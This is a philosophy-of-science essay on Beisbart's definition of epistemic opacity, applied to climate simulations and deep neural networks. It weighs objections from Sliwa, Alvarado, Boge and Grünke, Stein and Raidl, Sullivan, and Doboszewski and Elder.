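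A related objection is that scientists could train themselves. Johannes Lenhard has argued that people who run a program many times and look at the images it produces can become familiar with how the model behaves. They might then answer what-if questions from experience, without running the program again. Beisbart agrees that this helps, but again points to the resources required, since every outcome needs its own set of neighbouring runs. He adds that the trained scientist will usually learn only the direction of a change, for example that more of one quantity means more rain, when she wants to know how much more. This second point would hold even if the runs took few resources. He also wants her to be able to say what would happen if the hardware failed, but by that standard almost nobody understands why a pocket calculator shows 4 for 2 + 2.

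Both objections depend on who is supposed to do the understanding. One could insist that opacity is a relation between humans and simulations, so that the scientist may not use further simulations to overcome it. Beisbart finds this plausible but does not rely on it. Scientists may run a program to verify it, so it would be strange to forbid them to run it to understand it. Perhaps the scientist and the computer together form the thinking system, an idea he had relied on in 2012. In 2021 he leaves open who does the understanding, and what "opacity" would mean for such a joint agent.

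Whether faster computers would make simulations transparent depends on this open question. If the joint agent counts, it can answer most what-if questions about HadCM3 within a day or two, and a faster machine would make the simulation more transparent. If only the human counts, a faster machine makes the simulation more transparent only to the extent that she learns from it. Beisbart's conclusion is much easier to defend on the second reading.

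### If understanding is only knowledge

Beisbart says that his definition does not presuppose any particular theory of understanding, but his argument that simulations are opaque does presuppose that understanding why p takes more than knowing why p. He has conceded that knowing why p is fairly easy, so if understanding took nothing more, simulations would not be very opaque. He admits that the distinction between knowing and understanding why p is "not completely uncontroversial".

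Paulina Sliwa (2015), in *Understanding and Knowing*, rejects it. She argues that someone understands why p if and only if she knows why p. In a standard counterexample, a father tells his young son that faulty wiring burned down their house. Critics say the son now knows why the house burned down but does not understand why, since he has no idea how wiring could cause a fire. Sliwa answers that the father knows more. He knows that frayed cables give off sparks and that some people burn their houses down for the insurance money, so the same sentence rules out more possibilities for him. On her view, the boy understands a little if he really knows that the wiring was to blame, but if he has no idea what wiring is, he does not know that it was to blame.

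Many philosophers of science have held a similar view. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, quotes Peter Lipton's view that understanding is "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". Hu (2019), in *Is knowledge of causes sufficient for understanding?*, argues that anyone who knows the cause of an event has at least a rudimentary understanding of why it happened.

Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, defends the distinction with an example that resembles Beisbart's. Alice reads in a reliable chemistry book that ammonia molecules are polar (one side is slightly more negative than the other) because they are pyramid-shaped. She now knows why they are polar, but when she learns that water molecules are bent, she may be unable to infer that water molecules are polar too. She lacks Hills' fourth ability, so she does not understand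 why ammonia molecules are polar. Morita also notes that Hu did not claim that such knowledge is enough for a "sophisticated understanding".

Sliwa could say that Alice understands a little and would understand more if she knew how shape and polarity are connected. Similarly, a scientist who knows the thin explanation of the 0.44 m rise in HadCM3 understands it a little. To understand it well, she would have to know, for example, how much of the rise depends on the treatment of clouds. That is ordinary factual knowledge, but it is just as hard to get as the ability to answer Beisbart's what-if questions. His argument therefore still works if the contrast is between a little knowledge that is easy to get and more knowledge that is hard to get, rather than between easy knowledge and hard understanding. His definition allows for this because it is about degrees.

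Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, reports that a 2017 paper by Sliwa required a "sufficient amount" of knowledge, which depends on the context. He objects that this leads to an infinite regress, because a person must know the context to tell which possibilities she has to rule out, and knowing the context requires ruling out further possibilities. An experienced climate scientist may avoid the regress if her training leads her to consider the right possibilities without first having to know which ones are right. But whether she understands the 0.44 m, and whether HadCM3 is opaque, would still depend on the context.

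### Obstacles for any agent

Beisbart defines opacity in terms of how hard something is for average scientists. Ramón Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limits of the people involved, and that cleverer or better-trained people would not reduce it. He calls this opacity "agent-neutral" or "agent-independent".

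A plausible candidate is the number of paths through a program, which Symons and Horner described as an obstacle to software testing in *Software Intensive Science* (2014). Thirty independent yes-or-no branches allow more than a billion paths, and each further branch can double the number. A faster tester could check more paths, but with a few dozen more branches she couldn't check them all either.

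Beisbart's definition can include such cases, since anything that stops every agent from understanding a simulation also stops average scientists. But it doesn't distinguish a simulation that better scientists could understand from one that nobody could. That difference matters when deciding whether to train people or rewrite the program. Beisbart could answer that limited speed is also a limit of agents, even if all of them share it.

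The number of paths also affects Beisbart's claim that knowing why p is not too difficult. To know the explanation within the model, a scientist must know that the simulation worked as intended. If tests on other paths give her little reason to believe that the run that led to 0.44 m worked as intended, even this thin explanation is hard to know.

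## From simulations to machine learning, 2021 to 2026

Beisbart discusses machine learning in only a few sentences near the end of his 2021 paper. He says his definition covers machine learning because it applies to every scientific method. He adds that it fits "extremely well" with Jenna Burrell's 2016 description of machine learning algorithms. She wrote that someone who receives an algorithm's decision rarely has "any concrete sense of how or why" the algorithm arrived at it. Because his notion of opacity has degrees, the claim that machine learning is even more opaque than simulation also makes sense under it, though he leaves open whether the claim is true.

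Beisbart's definition matches Burrell's account less closely than he suggests. Her recipient could be a person whose loan application a bank's software has rejected, while his definition concerns average scientists who have built the program themselves. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) note in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that Burrell traced opacity to the complexity of the algorithms, to people's lack of technical training, and to corporate or state secrecy. Only complexity would be a problem for Beisbart's scientists, who know the details of their own program.

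### Neural networks

Beisbart and Räz (2022) looked more closely at machine learning in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of what philosophers have written about making it understandable. They concentrate on deep neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers, and a deep network has many layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function.

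Nobody chooses the final weights by hand. In the usual method the computer starts with random weights, compares the network's answers with known correct answers, and adjusts every weight a little to reduce the error:

w(new) = w(old) − ε × g

Here g is the rate at which the error grows as this weight grows, and ε, the learning rate, scales the adjustment. Like the Euler method for the pendulum, this is a simple rule for moving from one state to the next, and the computer applies it a great many times.

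Beisbart and Räz find deep networks opaque in Humphreys' sense, since no human can follow their computations in a reasonable time, either in training or in use. They also find the networks opaque in the broader sense of 2021, because people do not know, for instance, which features of an image a network responds to. But they point out that some machine learning is easy to follow. A small decision tree reaches its answer through a short series of questions that anyone can read. So the claim that machine learning is more opaque than simulation can't be true of all machine learning.

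The older definition is still used alongside the new one. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* explains the opacity of these models in Humphreys' words and refers readers to Beisbart's 2021 paper, which rejects that definition as too narrow.

### A reconstruction for one network

Beisbart did not work through his 2021 definition for a particular network, but one can reconstruct how it would apply. Suppose a network classifies photographs of moles as harmless or malignant, and it labels one malignant. In 2021 he distinguished three explanations of an outcome, and only the explanation within the model was simple enough for a human to know.

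The physical explanation, in terms of circuits and currents, is as hopeless for the network as for HadCM3. The computational explanation starts with the brightness of each pixel and follows every multiplication and addition to the final label. By Beisbart's standard, this explanation is also too complicated to know.

The two methods differ in the explanation within the model. In HadCM3, the intermediate numbers describe the model's atmosphere and ocean, so a scientist can say that the ocean warmed and expanded. In the network, the first numbers describe a photograph and the last ones a diagnosis, but nobody knows what most of the numbers in between describe, if anything. An explanation in terms of moles rather than arithmetic may therefore not exist, or at least nobody may have one.

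One could explain the network's output just as simply, though this explains no more than the similar account of the 0.44 m did: the network is this function, it received this photograph, and the computer evaluated the function correctly. The last part is even easier to establish than for a climate model, because the computer has no differential equations to approximate. But the explanation works only if a file full of weights counts as something the scientist knows. If it does, it is easy to know why either method produced its result. If it doesn't, the network is harder to know than the simulation, and it is more opaque for a reason that has little to do with the number of computations.

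Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, had drawn a similar contrast using particle physics. The simulations for ATLAS, a detector at CERN, involve about a million lines of code and combine models from many parts of physics. Some of these models are only formulas fitted to measurements. Boge and Grünke attribute the opacity of such simulations to complexity, since nobody can predict the combined effect of all these modelling choices. They argue that the opacity of deep learning comes from the method itself.

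They also argue that neither kind of opacity would remain for Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that calculates vastly faster than any human. Every step of a program follows fixed rules, so the demon could work through it. Boge and Grünke therefore call both kinds contingent, meaning that they depend on the abilities of the person who wants to know. Opacity would be fundamental only if it affected every possible agent.

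### Cheap reruns and expensive retraining

Beisbart's main reply to the rerunning objection was that finding out what a changed climate model would do takes too much computing time. This reply is much weaker for the trained network. To find out whether the network would still label the mole malignant if it were lighter, the scientist edits the photograph and usually has the answer almost at once. She can also find out what would have produced a different label by editing the photograph until the label changes.

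If the machine's answers count towards the scientist's understanding, she has much of what Hills requires, and the network is in this respect less opaque than HadCM3. Few people who call neural networks black boxes would accept that. She may have a thousand correct answers about edited photographs and still not see what they have in common. The network is therefore a stronger reason than the climate model was to say that what-if answers are not enough for understanding, or that the scientist must be able to work them out herself.

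The cost reply becomes strong again when the question is about training. The network's weights depend on the photographs it was trained on, so a scientist may want to know what its output would have been if it had been trained on others. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, argues that explanations of machine learning should cover such contrasts between models and between data sets, as well as between inputs. To answer such a question directly, she has to retrain the network, which can be expensive, and the next question requires another training run.

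How opaque the network is therefore depends on what counts as the method. Most what-if questions take little effort to answer if the method is only showing photographs to a finished network, but many take more if it includes the training. Beisbart's default setting, in which scientists have built everything and applied it for the first time, leaves unclear whether he would include the training.

Scientists can also look for a simpler model that imitates the network, at least for photographs similar to the one in question. Beisbart and Räz describe a dilemma for this strategy, in that a completely accurate explanation of a large network would be as complicated as the network itself, while a simple one would be partly false. They suggest requiring explanations to be true but allowing understanding to rest on simplifications, as long as the person knows where they are inaccurate.

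This solution fits awkwardly with the 2021 definition, which requires both knowledge and understanding, because nobody can know a false explanation. A doctor with a good simplified model might predict nearly all the network's labels and so understand the network rather well, but the only explanation she would know is the thin one about a function and a file of weights. The definition leaves open whether it is enough to know one explanation and understand the network through another.

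### Why training is hard to follow

Doboszewski and Elder report that Florian Boge distinguished between opacity about how a deep network learns and opacity about what it has learned. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, examine the first, which they call learning opacity and define as a lack of understanding of how the weights develop during training. Engineers often can't foresee how training will go, even though they have the learning rule, the data and the source code.

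Stein and Raidl trace this to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature. The first is sensitivity to the starting point. They illustrate it with a formula that biologists use for the size of a population from one generation to the next:

x(new) = 4 × x(old) × (1 − x(old))

After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.530, but a starting value of 0.52 leads to about 0.996. For neural networks, the method of drawing the random initial weights is what matters. In a 2015 study by He and colleagues, a network learned with one method but failed to learn with another that differed in only one parameter.

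The second property is feedback. Each weight's adjustment depends on all the other weights and affects all their later adjustments. Researchers therefore have no manageable theory of how the individual weights of realistic networks develop, and rely on experiments and statistics instead. The third property is sensitivity to the training data and their order. Stein and Raidl cite a 2017 experiment in which Koh and Liang altered a single training image too slightly for people to notice, and the network then changed its answers for 16 of 30 test images. The experiment shows that looking at the training data is sometimes not enough to tell what a network will learn. It doesn't show that ordinary small changes have such large effects, because the altered image was an adversarial example, meaning that Koh and Liang had searched for a harmful alteration.

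Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity is not due to cognitive limits. They also conclude that some of it may be irreducible, because a network without these properties would learn in a fundamentally different way. Boge and Grünke's demon is a problem for the first claim. The demon could calculate the whole course of training, however sensitive and entangled the process was, so human cognitive limits must be part of the explanation.

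The second claim is also doubtful, given a case that Stein and Raidl themselves describe. In 2010 Glorot and Bengio found that some ways of setting the initial weights push many neurons into a range where their output hardly responds to their input. The weights then change very little during training, and learning slows down or stops. Training remained as sensitive to the initial weights as before, but researchers now understood one reason why. So a process can become less opaque while keeping all the properties that make it hard to understand.

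### Symptoms and diagnoses

Beisbart returned to machine learning in the opening chapter of *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning*, edited by Durán and Pozzi (2026). He starts from statements by working scientists and other commentators about the opacity of machine learning, rather than from the dictionary meaning of "opaque", as he had in 2021. He finds that these statements all describe scientists having trouble reaching certain epistemic achievements, such as accurately predicting what a model will do.

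He treats these difficulties as symptoms that Humphreys' opacity, which applies to some forms of machine learning, only partly explains. Another partial cause is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. "Opacity" can then refer to all the difficulties together or to one more specific problem that does much to explain them.

The 2021 definition fits neither option exactly. It is narrower than the umbrella term because it covers only one achievement, knowing and understanding why an outcome arose, while the 2026 chapter covers various achievements. It is also a poor diagnosis. On Hills' account, which Beisbart used in 2021, understanding includes being able to infer what would happen in slightly different cases. It would therefore be almost circular to say that scientists can't predict a network's answers to similar photographs because they don't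 understand it. The lack of higher-level descriptions is a better candidate for the specific problem, since it could explain failures of both prediction and understanding.

The umbrella term is safer as long as several partial causes remain. Anyone who prefers the narrower use has to show that one cause matters much more than the others. But the umbrella term does little to help a researcher who wants to reduce opacity, because a remedy for one difficulty may do nothing for another.

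### What a higher-level description would add

An example from Boge and Grünke shows what can be missing. In 2014 Baldi and colleagues trained networks to recognise simulated particle collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson, and to tell them apart from collisions that end in the same particles without it. Physicists would normally combine the measurements into more meaningful quantities first. If a particle decays into two others with energies E₂ and E₃ and momenta p₂ and p₃, they can work out its mass m from

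m² = (E₂ + E₃)² − |p₂ + p₃|²

in units where the speed of light is 1. The two kinds of collision should then show peaks at different masses. Shallow networks that received such quantities along with the basic measurements did well. Deep networks that received only the basic measurements did better.

The deep networks had evidently found combinations of the measurements that were at least as useful as the masses the physicists used, but nobody could describe these combinations in physical terms. Boge and Grünke conclude that the better performance came with a loss of insight into how the physical quantities are related. In a simulation, by contrast, scientists supply the higher-level description themselves when they write down the model.

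Humphreys had noticed this problem long before. Boge and Grünke quote a passage in his 2004 book where he says that neural networks, as models of thinking, lack an explicit algorithm at the right level of description. His definition of opacity mentions only unknown elements, however, so it does not cover this problem.

Some other complicated systems have useful higher-level descriptions. Stein and Raidl mention the Lotka–Volterra model, which describes how predator and prey populations rise and fall without following individual hunts. They think finding a suitably coarse description of neural networks could be a promising approach.

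### Can opaque methods be good enough?

Beisbart and Räz report that the philosopher Emily Sullivan blames "link uncertainty" for keeping scientists from learning about the world with machine learning, and doubts that opacity is the obstacle. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence about how a model is connected to what it is supposed to represent. Someone can use a program to calculate factorials without knowing how it works. Similarly, Sullivan argues, a network that recognises melanoma can improve scientists' understanding of melanoma if they have good evidence for the link, even though they know little about how the network works.

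The comparison with factorials is imperfect, because mathematicians know exactly what a factorial is, whereas the features that the melanoma network uses may be what the scientists want to discover. But Sullivan's view is compatible with Beisbart's definition, because she is concerned with understanding melanoma and he with understanding why the network gave its answer. Her argument mainly weakens one of his reasons for caring about opacity, the hope that scientists can transfer their understanding of a model to the real system.

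Doboszewski and Elder make a related case for reliability, in the spirit of computational reliabilism, for the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes that produced the first images of black holes. Its data arrive faster than researchers can analyse them, and machine learning could help. Doboszewski and Elder would trust an opaque method if its training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities, if researchers keep track of its biases, and if they have tested it where other methods have already given results. In unexplored areas, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

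They find a model for this in a search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope images. More than 11,000 volunteers identified 1,488 asteroid trails, and a machine learning system trained on these found 2,487 new ones. Experts confirmed 1,701 of them. The search was trustworthy even though nobody knew how the system recognised the trails, but much of that trustworthiness came from the experts' checks, which left almost a third of the system's finds unconfirmed.

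Opacity matters more when a method fails. In a cosmological study from 2022, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained a model to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy. Its estimates came within about 10% of the true value, but a model trained on galaxies from one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another. The researchers could not easily find out why, because nobody knew what the model had learned.

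According to Doboszewski and Elder, the more worrying opacity in black hole research comes from ordinary simulations of the hot, magnetised gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. The telescope's researchers compared these simulations with eleven observed properties, and none of their standard models reproduced all eleven. Six models with less usual assumptions matched all eleven at first, but each failed at least one test when the researchers ran them for longer. They could not tell whether the physics was incomplete, a measurement was wrong or the calculations were inaccurate. Machine learning methods trained on such simulations can inherit their faults.

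Doboszewski and Elder use "opacity" in a different sense from Beisbart. They adopt Eric Winsberg's definition, on which a model is opaque if its users do not fully understand what makes it succeed or fail. They are much less worried about similar simulations of the black hole in the galaxy M87, because some of those do match the observations. A good match does not make a simulation less opaque on Beisbart's definition, since it does not help anyone understand why the simulated gas behaves as it does. Even a scientist who perfectly understood every simulation of Sagittarius A* would still have to find out whether one of the eleven measurements was wrong.
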